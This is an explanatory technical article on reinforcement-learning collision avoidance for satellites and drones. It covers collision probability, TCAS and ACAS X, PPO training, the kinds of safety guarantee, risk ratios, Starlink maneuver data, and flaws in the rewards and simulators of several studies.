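# Collision avoidance for spacecraft and drones learned with reinforcement learning: what safety can and cannot be guaranteed

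## How collision avoidance works and how a controller learns it

Collision avoidance means detecting when a craft's path may soon meet another object and changing the path in time. Satellite operators do it with orbit predictions and small engine burns. Airliners carry a system that issues climb or descend instructions to the pilot. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns a controller by trying commands in a simulator, receiving a numerical reward for the results, and shifting toward the commands that earned more. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns the craft's observations into commands. Researchers have trained policies for satellites dodging debris, for spacecraft approaching one another, and for drones that share the air with airplanes. Most of the spacecraft policies have flown only in simulation, so anyone who wants to use one has to work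 out what they can guarantee about its behavior outside simulation.

### Three tasks

Suppose a satellite in low orbit and a piece of an old rocket may pass very close to each other five days from now. Engineers call this predicted close approach a conjunction. Radars and telescopes on the ground track the fragment, and the satellite's operator receives a series of conjunction data messages about it. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) models a satellite that gets a new message about every eight hours. Each message gives the time left until closest approach, the size, position and velocity of both objects, and a covariance matrix for each, which describes how wrong the position may be and in which directions. The satellite can make a short burn along its direction of flight, which lifts it into a slightly higher,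 slower orbit so that it reaches the crossing point late. A second burn brings it back. At each message, the choice is to burn now or wait. The main uncertainty is where the two objects will be, and it shrinks as the days pass.

Now put a small inspection craft ten meters from a satellite that has stopped working. It measures its position and velocity relative to the target, often from camera images, and it commands thrust along three axes. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 application papers, give the usual equations of motion for a target on a circular orbit:

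$$\ddot x - 2n\dot y - 3n^2x = a_x,\qquad \ddot y + 2n\dot x = a_y,\qquad \ddot z + n^2z = a_z$$

Here $x$ points away from Earth, $y$ along the orbit and $z$ sideways, $n$ is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, and $a$ is the commanded acceleration. Because of the terms in $n$, a craft with its engines off drifts relative to the target, so holding position uses fuel and switching off the thrusters is itself a maneuver. If the craft starts at rest ten meters above the target in low orbit, ten minutes later it is about seventeen meters above and a few meters behind. Uncertainty comes from navigation error and the target's own motion, which may include tumbling. Conventional controllers include model predictive control, which recomputes the best sequence of thrusts at every step and carries out only the first.

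A drone that meets a light airplane has less time to react than either spacecraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance in the air as taking place mostly in the final minute before a potential collision. Many aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers an interrogation with identity and altitude, and many also broadcast their satellite-navigation position. A glider or an ultralight may do neither, in which case the drone needs its own radar or cameras to detect it. The drone can change its vertical speed or turn. Airliners receive only vertical instructions, but small unmanned aircraft often climb poorly, so avoidance systems designed for them also use turns. These systems have to work with noisy sensors and unpredictable maneuvers by the other pilot. If a person has to carry out the instruction, the response time is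 also uncertain.

### In orbit: screening, a probability and a threshold

In its handbook of best practices for operators, NASA (2026) divides collision avoidance into three steps. The first is screening, in which US Space Command moves an imaginary volume, usually an ellipsoid, along the satellite's predicted path and lists every tracked object that enters it. The second is risk assessment, which estimates how likely each listed approach is to end in impact. If the risk is high enough, the operator takes the third step and plans a mitigation, normally a burn.

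The probability of collision is the standard measure of that likelihood. Close encounters in low orbit happen at such speed that analysts treat the relative motion as a straight line and look only at the plane perpendicular to it. They assume that position errors follow a Gaussian distribution and ask how much of it falls within a disc whose radius $R$ is the sum of the two objects' radii. When the disc is small compared with the errors, Ferrara and colleagues use the approximation

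$$\hat P_C=\frac{R^2}{2\sqrt{\det\Sigma}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m\right)$$

where $m$ is the predicted miss in that plane and $\Sigma$ is the combined covariance of the two positions.

Better tracking can raise or lower the calculated collision probability, even when the predicted miss distance stays the same. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 meters, a predicted miss of 200 meters, and equally large errors in both directions, a standard deviation of one kilometer gives a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Reducing the standard deviation to 140 meters raises the probability to about 1 in 4,300, but reducing it further to 50 meters lowers it to less than 1 in 500,000. A low probability can therefore mean that the objects will miss each other, or that their positions are too uncertain to tell. For this reason, NASA wants operators to check whether the tracking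 data are good enough before they act on the probability.

The handbook recommends a maneuver if the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 at the last moment the operator can commit to one. The burn should reduce that probability by a factor of about 30, to roughly 3 in a million, without raising the probability for any other conjunction above the threshold. Deciding when to burn is harder. An early burn can be small, but most conjunctions fade to low risk as tracking improves, so an operator who waits will often not have to move at all. If the risk remains, the later burn must be larger. NASA offers no clear rule for the timing and notes that it often depends on staffing. Ferrara and colleagues use a fixed cut-off 24 hours before closest approach as their conventional baseline.

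In the opinion article *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, Oktenli (2026) argues that the probability is an estimate that depends on a model, and that crossing the threshold should start an analysis rather than automatically trigger a maneuver. Two encounters with the same probability can call for different actions if one involves outdated data or another satellite that may also move. If two operators maneuver without telling each other, they can cause a collision that would not have happened had both stayed on course.

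The US Space Force generated about 600,000 conjunction data messages a day in 2023, triple the 2020 rate, according to the German Aerospace Center's page *Collision avoidance*. A typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of alerts a week, according to the European Space Agency's project description *Software technologies supporting CREAM*. Filtering leaves about two that need an analyst, and each of the agency's satellites can expect more than one avoidance maneuver a year.

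### In the air: from rules to a table

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which runs on hand-written rules described by Katz and colleagues. TCAS extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set limits, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then tries the instructions available in that direction and issues the mildest one that achieves the required separation.

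In simulation studies, TCAS cuts the estimated risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews obey. Its weakness is that it assumes aircraft fly in straight lines and pilots follow its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control against its TCAS instruction. Its rules also produce too many nuisance alerts in dense traffic, and they interact so heavily that a small change to one can shift both the alert rate and the collision risk in ways engineers struggle to predict.

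Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a large table. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds and time remaining, the table holds a score for every possible instruction, and the system issues the one with the best score. Engineers compute the scores by solving a Markov decision process, the same mathematical framework that reinforcement learning uses.

### The decision problem

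A Markov decision process describes a series of choices with uncertain results. It has a set of states $s$ (the situation now), a set of actions $a$ (the commands available), transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, and a reward $r$ for each step. The word "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its quality is the expected discounted return, which Lu and colleagues write as

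$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over the starting situations, the policy's choices and the randomness of the world. $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With one-second steps, a collision a minute away counts for 55 percent of its full penalty if $\gamma=0.99$, but only 0.2 percent if $\gamma=0.9$. At the lower value, the penalty has almost no effect on what the policy learns to do a minute before a collision.

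The ACAS X model assigns a large penalty to reaching a collision state and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. It treats the intruder's acceleration and the pilot's response delay as random. Engineers divide the states into a finite grid and work backward from the moment of closest approach. For each state and instruction, they average the values of the possible next states, weighted by probability. They keep the best instruction for each state, then repeat the calculation one time step earlier. The resulting table produces behavior that no one specified directly. For example, when an intruder is still some way off and almost exactly level, the best choice is often to wait, because it is not yet clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. In flight the true state is uncertain, so the system averages the table's values over the possible states.

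The engineers write down the probabilities and solve the model here, without any trial and error. Automated avoidance systems in service do not necessarily use reinforcement learning either. Starlink satellites maneuver on their own when the collision probability crosses a threshold, according to the Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, and SpaceX (2026) reports that rule, with extra miss-distance criteria, to the US communications regulator. ESA (2026) describes its AutoCA software as decision support that assesses conjunction messages and recommends maneuvers to an operator. Lu and colleagues count only two separate demonstrations in orbit among their 203 papers on learned spacecraft control, and neither involved avoiding debris. One was of satellite pointing, and the other used a free-flying robot on the International Space Station.

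### One training cycle

Reinforcement learning tackles the same problem without written-down probabilities, using only a simulator that produces the next state and a reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights of the policy network directly. A widely used one is proximal policy optimization, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. A drone's reward might be −1 for an avoidance maneuver and −1,000 for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

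1. The current policy flies a batch of simulated encounters, perhaps thousands. During training it draws its commands at random from the probabilities that the network outputs. In one encounter, with an intruder level and 25 seconds away, those are 50 percent for climb, 30 percent for descend and 20 percent for no change. The draw is "descend", and the drone gets through safely. The return from that point is −1.

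2. A second network, the value network, estimates the return that the policy usually gets from each state. Here its estimate was −40, roughly a 4 percent chance of failure. The difference between the actual and the estimated return is the advantage $A_t$, in this case +39. Descending turned out much better than usual.

3. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. A single lucky encounter should not rewrite the policy, so proximal policy optimization limits the incentive. With $w_t$ the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one, it maximizes the batch average of

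$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" confines $w_t$ to the given range and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Once the probability of descending has risen from 30 to 36 percent, this encounter gives no further push.

4. The value network trains on the new returns, the algorithm discards the batch, and the updated policy flies the next one.

Training repeats this cycle until the average return stops rising, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best one. A policy-gradient method gradually improves the policy it starts with, and two runs with different random seeds can produce different policies. The backward calculation behind ACAS X, by contrast, does find the best policy for its gridded model.

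### Why engineers want it anyway

The strongest reason to use a neural network instead of a table is the table's size. Five state variables with 20 grid values each make 3.2 million states, which a computer handles easily. A docking spacecraft has to track its relative position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, usually described by 13 numbers, and the same grid would need about 80 quadrillion states. A neural network can take those 13 numbers or a camera image as input without a grid.

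Speed is another reason to use a learned policy, mainly for drones and docking spacecraft. A trained network computes a command with simple arithmetic, while an optimizer has to search for one each time and may not find it. In one comparison that Lu and colleagues review, on keeping satellites in their assigned orbits, the learned policy ran much faster and completed every test. The optimizer failed some tests but used less fuel when it succeeded. Saving milliseconds does little for a satellite avoiding debris, because new data arrive every several hours and NASA asks operators of self-maneuvering satellites to allow up to 16 hours for Space Command to screen a planned burn against everyone else's. A learned policy might instead save analysts' time on the go/no-go decision, which DLR singles out, since software already handles most of the other steps.

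That decision also suits reinforcement learning. It is a sequence of choices between burning and waiting, where waiting gives more information but increases the fuel needed. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) argues for reinforcement learning on this ground, citing the need to continuously balance safety, fuel and mission goals under uncertainty. When the observations leave out part of the state, engineers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process and often give the network a memory of past observations. Lu and colleagues caution that such a memory does not automatically give a correct estimate of the hidden part. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but say these techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe.

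### What an average return leaves out

The drone's rewards can favor a policy that sometimes fails. A policy that maneuvers in every encounter and never has a near mid-air collision has an average return of −1. A policy that maneuvers in one encounter out of ten and fails in one out of 2,000 averages −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6, so training favors it. Making the collision penalty ten times larger reverses this ranking, but a policy with the same maneuver rate that fails once in 20,000 encounters would then score −0.6 and again rank higher. With any finite penalty, a policy can raise its score by accepting some rare failures in exchange for fewer maneuvers. Constrained training caps an expected cost separately from the reward, but individual flights can still exceed the cap.

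The average also covers only the simulated encounters that the designers chose to generate, in the proportions they chose, with the sensor errors and pilot delays they thought of. An intruder that behaves in a way the simulator never produces has no weight in $J$, but the network will still output a command when it meets one. The ACAS X table has the same limitation, even though it is optimal for its model. Its developers had to test it in large numbers of simulated encounters and in real flights before regulators would accept it.

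## Stating what safe means for a given craft

A reward ranks one behavior above another, but it sets no standard that a finished controller can pass or fail. For that, an engineer has to write a requirement, preferably before training starts. For an inspection craft near a dead satellite, it might read like this:

> Whenever the craft starts 10 to 100 meters from the target, at a relative speed below 10 centimeters per second, it stays more than 5 meters from the target for the next three hours. This holds as long as its position estimate is off by less than 30 centimeters, every thruster delivers thrust within 5 percent of the command, and the target does not fire its own engines.

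The numbers are illustrative, but a tester could check each of them. The requirement has a failure event (coming within 5 meters), a time horizon (three hours) and an operating domain (the declared range of conditions in which the claim should hold). It also has assumptions about sensors, actuators and the other craft. If one of these is missing, two engineers can disagree about whether the same flight passed. The controller still meets this requirement if a thruster sticks open and pushes the craft into the target, so someone else must be responsible for the thrusters.

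### What counts as a failure

In the air, the usual failure event is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues explain that this event suits simulation because a program can detect it from the aircraft's positions without knowing their shapes. They put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below 0.1. The dimensions reflect the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small drones. Shrinking the volume lowers the failure count even if the controller stays the same. If aircraft pass each other at random offsets, halving both dimensions removes about three quarters of the failures.

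So a requirement has to specify the collision volume. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* criticizes a Canadian advisory circular on detect-and-avoid (DAA) systems, which replace a pilot's visual lookout on a drone, for not defining this volume, so each developer could choose its own. The standards for encounters between two drones are unfinished. The standards body ASTM (2025) sets performance thresholds for encounters between drones and crewed aircraft, but for two drones it defines only a metric and leaves the thresholds for later.

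Collisions in orbit are so rare that an operator cannot test for them directly, so the working requirement limits the calculated probability of collision at the last moment when a burn is still possible. NASA also calls for a maneuver if the predicted miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius, whatever the probability. It lets an operator with more conjunctions than it can handle accept a risk about ten times higher where a collision would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. A satellite can satisfy all of these rules and still collide, because the rules concern predictions.

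### Horizon, domain and assumptions

A short time horizon can make a dangerous flight look safe. An inspection craft that is rushing toward its target when the three hours end has still met the requirement above. The engineer can rule this out by also requiring the craft to finish in a state from which it can keep clear of the target. Similarly, a satellite burn that avoids one conjunction may create another days later, so NASA wants operators to have the whole path after the burn screened against the full catalog of tracked objects.

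A passing result applies only within the stated operating domain. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), an earlier edition of the drone standard, restricts the drone's size, its speed and the airspace, and assumes that it meets crewed aircraft infrequently. The current edition mentions further restrictions by place, time of day or weather. It does not cover avoiding birds, weather, terrain or obstacles, so a drone that meets the whole standard could still collide with terrain.

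Assumptions about other craft are the hardest to enforce. SpaceX had to report every case between December 2025 and May 2026 in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. It reported 22 and attributed none of them to its satellites' own decisions. In 19 cases, the prediction for the other object was too inconsistent, too inaccurate or too late. Five of those involved newly launched payloads that had entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening, and another five involved a single badly tracked satellite with long booms. In the other three cases, the website that distributes conjunction messages was down.

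The filing also includes a complaint that some operators report unrealistically small errors for their own satellites. Such reports can hide a real risk. Suppose two objects have a combined radius of 5 meters and a predicted miss distance of 200 meters. If an operator reports a standard deviation of 50 meters when the true one is 140, a satellite that follows NASA's threshold does not maneuver when it should, but a Starlink satellite still would, because its threshold is much lower.

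A requirement should also specify what happens when an assumption fails. Oktenli argues that an automated system should then have less freedom to act, and that running out of time does not justify giving it more freedom.

### Five claims that all pass for guarantees

Engineers use "guarantee" for at least five different claims. In the table, $F$ is the event that an encounter or flight ends in failure.

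| Claim | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe | For every start in the domain and every disturbance the assumptions allow, the state stays outside the unsafe set up to time $H$ | The inspection craft never comes within 5 meters |
| Failure probability | $P(F)\le\delta$ | At most one near mid-air collision in 10,000 encounters |
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d$ | On average, at most 0.1 seconds per flight inside a forbidden zone |
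| Risk ratio | $P(F\text{ with the system})\,/\,P(F\text{ without it})\le\rho$ | A tenth of the near mid-air collisions that would happen without it |
| Test score | $k$ failures in $n$ tests | No failures in 1,000 simulated encounters |

The first claim is the strongest, but only while its assumptions hold. If a sensor exceeds its error limit in one encounter out of 1,000, the failure probability can be as high as 1 in 1,000 even if the proof is correct. When the assumptions hold, the failure probability is zero, and so is any cost that counts only unsafe states. The risk ratio is also zero, provided some encounters would have failed without the system. A controller can meet this claim and still be useless, for example if an inspection craft stays safe by backing away from its target and never returning.

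A bound on the failure probability limits the average over encounters, which are usually drawn from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet. A controller can satisfy a limit of 1 in 10,000 and still fail every time in one geometry, if that geometry is rare enough. The bound also doesn't show that the system helps. If 1 encounter in 20,000 would end in failure without avoidance, a system that fails in 1 in 10,000 doubles the risk.

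An expected-cost limit bounds the probability of failure, though often loosely. Suppose the controller acts once a second and each second inside a forbidden zone costs 1. If the average cost per flight is at most 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 10 percent of flights can enter the zone, because each flight that enters costs at least 1. The limit does not distinguish between one flight in ten entering for one second and one flight in a hundred staying for ten seconds, since both average 0.1.

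Discounting the cost weakens the bound further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation one minute into the flight adds only 0.55 to the discounted cost, so up to 18 percent of flights could have one at that point, and with $\gamma=0.9$ every flight could.

A test score by itself describes only the tests. It supports a bound on the failure probability, at some level of confidence, if the engineers drew the tests independently from the operating domain and did not tune the controller on them. A stricter bound requires more tests. One real failure within the stated assumptions is enough to disprove a claim that the craft never fails under them.

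### What a risk ratio permits

Regulators around the world accept the risk ratio as a safety measure, according to Katz and colleagues. For TCAS, the ratio is about 0.13 with one aircraft equipped and 0.016 with both. However, the expected number of collisions cannot be calculated from the ratio alone.

Suppose a drone comes close to a crewed aircraft once in 100 flight hours, and one in 100 of these encounters would become a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft avoided the other. An avoidance system with a risk ratio of 0.1 cuts the number of near mid-air collisions to a tenth. If one in ten of those is an actual collision, the drone has one collision per million flight hours. American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one per 4 million. If the drone instead flies where it meets crewed aircraft only once in 1,000 hours, the same system gives one collision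 per 10 million hours, a lower rate than general aviation's. The assumed encounter rate can therefore matter as much as the controller.

Some authorities start from an absolute target instead. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* sets the goal that drone flights pose no more risk to uninvolved people and aircraft than crewed aviation does.

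ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, derives the ratio from what human pilots achieve. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to study how pilots look for other aircraft, and fed data from 137 pilots into thousands of simulated encounters. They argue that because the pilot of a crewed aircraft usually cannot see a small drone, the drone has to do at least as well as two pilots who are both looking out. That seems a fair benchmark, though it depends on the pilots, and the less experienced ones often searched only a narrow range of angles. The standard may change as a result, since ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* lists this research among the results to review when refining the risk ratios.

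A low risk ratio also leaves room for collisions that the system itself causes. Imagine 100,000 encounters, of which 1,000 would end in a near mid-air collision without avoidance. The system prevents 920 of these and fails to prevent 80. In 20 other encounters, the aircraft would have passed safely, but an altitude error leads the system to command a climb into the intruder's path. The ratio is

$$\frac{80+20}{1{,}000}=0.1$$

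Safety engineers call the 80 failures unresolved and the 20 induced. A system with 100 unresolved failures and no induced ones has the same ratio. Because most encounters are harmless to begin with, a system can induce 20 failures here by turning only about one safe encounter in 5,000 into a failure. If those 20 are unacceptable, induced failures need a separate limit. Formal analysis can sometimes find induced failures that random testing misses.

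Satellite rules have a similar gap. Suppose a burn reduces the collision probability of one conjunction from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in a million but raises three others from almost nothing to 0.9 in 10,000 each. Each conjunction is now within NASA's limits, yet the total risk has risen from 2 to about 2.7 in 10,000. NASA says an operator could plan around the combined risk of all upcoming conjunctions, but considers it generally acceptable to check each one separately.

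### From a fleet's risk budget to one decision

Combined risk matters most for a large fleet. In the same six months, first-generation Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance maneuvers and second-generation satellites made 142,015, or 207,152 in total, SpaceX reports. The satellites move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. If every conjunction had sat exactly at that threshold and no satellite had moved, the expected number of collisions would have been

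$$207{,}152\times 3\times10^{-7}\approx 0.06$$

or about one every eight years.

The true figure is probably higher, because the threshold is a minimum and some of these conjunctions must have been well above it. The filing does not give their distribution, but if the average collision probability was 1 in 100,000, not maneuvering would have meant about two expected collisions in six months. However, SpaceX also uses miss-distance criteria, so it may have made some maneuvers when the probability was below the threshold.

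The probabilities may also be wrong. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that they are highly inaccurate because nobody can predict changes in air drag. Better tracking would have lowered the estimated risk of most of the conjunctions, but that does not affect this calculation because a correct probability already allows for it.

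None of this measures the risk that remains after the maneuvers. In the same article, the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis estimates this risk at about one in a million per maneuver and warns that it would add up to a serious risk over a million maneuvers. He is right that the risk adds up, but his figure cannot be typical of Starlink now, because it is higher than the threshold at which the satellites move. Over 207,152 maneuvers, it would give 0.2 expected collisions, more than three times the estimate for not moving at all. If each maneuver instead cut a risk at the threshold by NASA's recommended factor of about 30, the expected collisions would total around 0.002.

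An operator can also run the calculation backward, from an acceptable total to a limit for each decision. Suppose the operator accepts a 1 percent chance of any collision in five years. At Starlink's current rate, that period contains about 2.07 million maneuvers. The chance of at least one collision can never exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, even if a solar storm spoils many predictions at once. An equal share for each maneuver is therefore

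$$p\le\frac{0.01}{2.07\times10^{6}}\approx 5\times10^{-9}$$

This limit is about 60 times lower than the threshold for moving, but it is still too high because it leaves none of the risk budget for conjunctions in which the satellite does not move. Ten million such conjunctions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of collision, would use up the entire budget. If the calculated probabilities might be ten times too low, the operator also has to divide the limit by ten.

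When a learned policy chooses between burning and waiting at every message, the limit on collision probability applies to the whole conjunction. A five-day warning with a message every eight hours gives about 15 choices, but waiting does not count against the limit as long as an adequate burn is still possible later. The limit is on the collision probability that remains after the last chance to act.

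Better decisions alone may not meet such a limit. Starlink's 22 failures are about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. If avoidance fails that often for a conjunction with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk is about 1 in 100 million, twice the allowance, even if every burn that takes place is perfect. Most of those failures came from poor predictions of the other object, so better tracking would help more than a better policy. The allowance will also shrink as traffic grows. By 2030, the fleet may be making more than a million maneuvers a year, and the same 1 percent budget over five years would then allow each maneuver a collision risk of at most 2 in a billion.

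## How learned controllers for debris and for drones are built

Once the requirement is set, an engineer must choose what the network observes, what it can command, how often it decides, what earns reward, and which simulated encounters it trains on. If one of these choices leaves out a hazard, longer training will not correct the omission.

### Observations

A conjunction data message can hold up to 90 relevant attributes. Ferrara and colleagues give their burn-or-wait policy two of them, the predicted miss distance and the standard deviation of the debris's position along its track. They chose the along-track error because it is usually far larger than the errors in other directions. The policy also receives the time left and a flag that records whether the satellite has already moved. It has no information about the direction of the miss, so it has to respond identically to some encounters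 with very different collision probabilities. For example, if the position error in the encounter plane is one kilometer in one direction and 50 meters in the other, a predicted miss of 200 meters along the first direction gives a collision probability almost 3,000 times as high as the same miss along the second.

*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* describes a policy for satellites in geostationary orbit. Its inputs are the satellite's own position, velocity and fuel, and the positions of up to 100 fragments. Because the inputs omit the fragments' velocities and the network has no memory, the policy cannot distinguish an approaching fragment from a receding one. In the last stage of training, every scenario contains a fragment on a collision course, so a policy can score well by moving away from whatever is near.

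Drones can observe each other through Remote ID, a radio broadcast of identity, position and speed that US rules require. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues trained policies for two companies' delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026). Each drone considers only the aircraft that will reach the next intersection or merging point before it does, which keeps the decision simple. It therefore does not observe a faster drone coming up from behind. The drone behind has to slow down, and it may be running the other company's policy.

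### Actions and decision times

A short list of actions makes learning easier but leaves some collisions unavoidable. The Dallas drones can only slow down, hold their speed or speed up along a fixed route. If two meet head-on on the same route, no choice of speed keeps them apart. The route planner therefore has to prevent such meetings, and the safety requirement has to list that as an assumption.

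Satellites that burn only along their direction of flight have the same problem. Such a burn changes when the satellite arrives, which helps if the debris crosses its path but not if the two meet head-on. The equations Ferrara and colleagues use add the whole along-track shift to the miss distance, but when two objects with equal speeds cross at right angles, only about 70 percent of the shift becomes clearance, and none does when they meet head-on.

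In *Collision Avoidance and Return Manoeuvre Optimisation for Low-Thrust Satellites Using Reinforcement Learning*, Solomon and Paduraru (2025) trained three controllers to avoid a fragment with a very weak thruster, starting four days ahead, and then return to the original orbit. The fragment arrives almost exactly head-on, at a closing speed of about 15 kilometers per second. As they describe it, the simulator compares the two positions only every ten minutes, so just one comparison falls near the encounter. If the satellite is two kilometers late at that instant, the episode counts as a collision avoided, although the two objects could still meet about a tenth of a second later. By this measure, all three controllers avoided the collision in all 30 test episodes. Their burns also changed the satellite's altitude slightly, which may have produced real misses, but the measure cannot confirm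 this.

The interval between decisions also determines what kind of emergency the policy learns to handle. Ferrara and colleagues' policy decides every eight hours, up to 21 times. The geostationary policy sets its thrust at every simulation step, nominally one second long, and a satellite that does nothing collides after 64 steps on average. With only about a minute to avoid a collision, the policy used an average of 888 meters per second of velocity change per episode, or 254 kilograms of fuel. A geostationary satellite typically needs about 50 meters per second a year to hold its position, so one maneuver would use almost 18 years' worth. The burns in Ferrara and colleagues' 24-hour baseline total roughly 5 centimeters per second. The geostationary study's 97.5 percent success rate therefore applies to last-minute escapes with perfect knowledge of where the fragments are, a different task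 from the one satellite operators face.

### Rewards

The reward total in the geostationary study is also a poor measure of safety. During training, a collision deducts 1,000 points. In the evaluation, it deducts only 50, while each step that the satellite spends at least 8 kilometers outside its safety radius adds 8,000. The learned policy averages about 35 million points per flight, nearly five times the score of a rule-based baseline. If every flight had ended in a collision on the last step, that average would have fallen by only about 50 points. Of the 1,000 test flights, 25 ended in a collision and another 5 ran out of fuel. The study's 97.5 percent success rate counts those 5 as successes; counting them as failures lowers it to 97 percent.

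Thresholds can hide failures in the same way. Solomon and Paduraru first counted a satellite as back in its original orbit if, among other limits, the orbit's tilt was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the original and the direction of its lowest point was within 10 radians, which is more than a full circle. This test was so easy that one controller "returned" in every episode. They then tightened the main limits to 10 meters in orbit size and a hundred-millionth of a radian in tilt, which is about 7 centimeters at that distance from the Earth's center. These limits were close to impossible to meet, and no controller returned in any episode. In the stricter setting, the controller with the best reward also switched its thrust back and forth so rapidly that Solomon and Paduraru call its maneuvers impractical.

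Other flaws show up only when someone adds up the reward for a bad flight. Sharifi and colleagues penalize a drone 1 point for coming within 100 meters of another, and the simulator then removes both drones. A drone flying just outside 100 meters loses 0.1 points per three-second step, so after thirty seconds it has lost as much as it would for a near-collision. It also loses 1 point if it fails to arrive within 18 minutes. A drone stuck close behind another can therefore lose fewer points by moving within 100 meters. The trained policies may not have learned to do this, but the reward allows it. An engineer can find such flaws before training by scoring a few bad flights by hand.

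One remedy is to remove the collision penalty from the reward and limit it separately. Lu and colleagues review a debris-avoidance policy that Mu and colleagues trained with this kind of constraint. The policy can handle a varying number of fragments.

### Simulators and training data

Few conjunctions in real data are dangerous. Ferrara and colleagues use a dataset that the European Space Agency released for a 2019 competition, with 161,124 messages about 11,155 conjunctions. Most of the messages give collision probabilities around $10^{-30}$. Only about 3 percent of the conjunctions, roughly 330, count as high-risk, which is too few to train on directly.

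Ferrara and colleagues therefore built a generator of synthetic conjunctions. From one message to the next, it multiplies the miss distance and the along-track error by independent random factors, with distributions fitted to the real messages. They also tried adding a random amount, but multiplication fit the data better. Keeping the factors independent simplifies the generator but makes its close calls unrealistic. At the last update, a predicted miss of 20 meters usually changes by no more than a few meters in the generator, even if the debris's position is uncertain by a kilometer. With real tracking, the new prediction could easily be several hundred meters. A policy trained on these sequences may learn to rely too heavily on a predicted near-hit.

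Other studies train only on emergencies. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Orbital Collision Avoidance in Partially Observable Environments*, Georges and Abdin (2026) generate encounters with misses of 0 to 50 meters so that every episode requires a maneuver. In the geostationary test, a satellite that did nothing collided in all 1,000 flights. Training did little to teach either policy to leave a harmless conjunction alone, although most real conjunctions prove harmless as tracking improves.

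Simplified physics also removes hazards. Several of the orbital simulators omit air drag, a main source of prediction error in low orbit. The parameter table in Solomon and Paduraru's paper lists an orbit whose lowest point would lie about 800 kilometers underground. This is probably a misprint, but a simulator that doesn't model the Earth as solid would still run that orbit. For drones, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) models each aircraft as a point moving along its route. That is adequate for studying traffic flow, but it leaves out how a particular airframe responds to a gust.

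### When to burn

Ferrara and colleagues' model weighs the better risk estimate that comes with waiting against the higher fuel cost of a late burn. For small maneuvers, their fuel equations reduce to

$$\Delta v\approx\frac{2s}{3t}$$

where $s$ is the distance by which the satellite has to shift along its track and $t$ is the time between the burn and closest approach. The formula covers both the burn out and the burn back. A shift of one kilometer costs about 8 millimeters per second if the satellite burns a day ahead, and a third of that if it burns three days ahead.

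The policy minimizes the expected value of

$$\eta\,C_{\text{fuel}}+(1-\eta)\,C_{\text{risk}}$$

The risk cost is 1 if the collision probability in the final state is above the threshold and −1 otherwise. The weight $\eta$ is 0.25 by default. With $\eta=1$ only fuel would matter, and the best policy would never maneuver. The policy was trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method older than proximal policy optimization, without a value network or clipping. The network is small, with two hidden layers, and the average reward leveled off after almost 1,500 rounds of 200 simulated conjunctions each.

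They compared the result with the conventional 24-hour cut-off.

| Conjunctions | Policy | Total fuel | Fuel per maneuver | Implied maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Learned | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | about 320 |
| Synthetic | 24-hour baseline | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | about 230 |
| Historical | Learned | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | about 230 |
| Historical | 24-hour baseline | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | about 130 |

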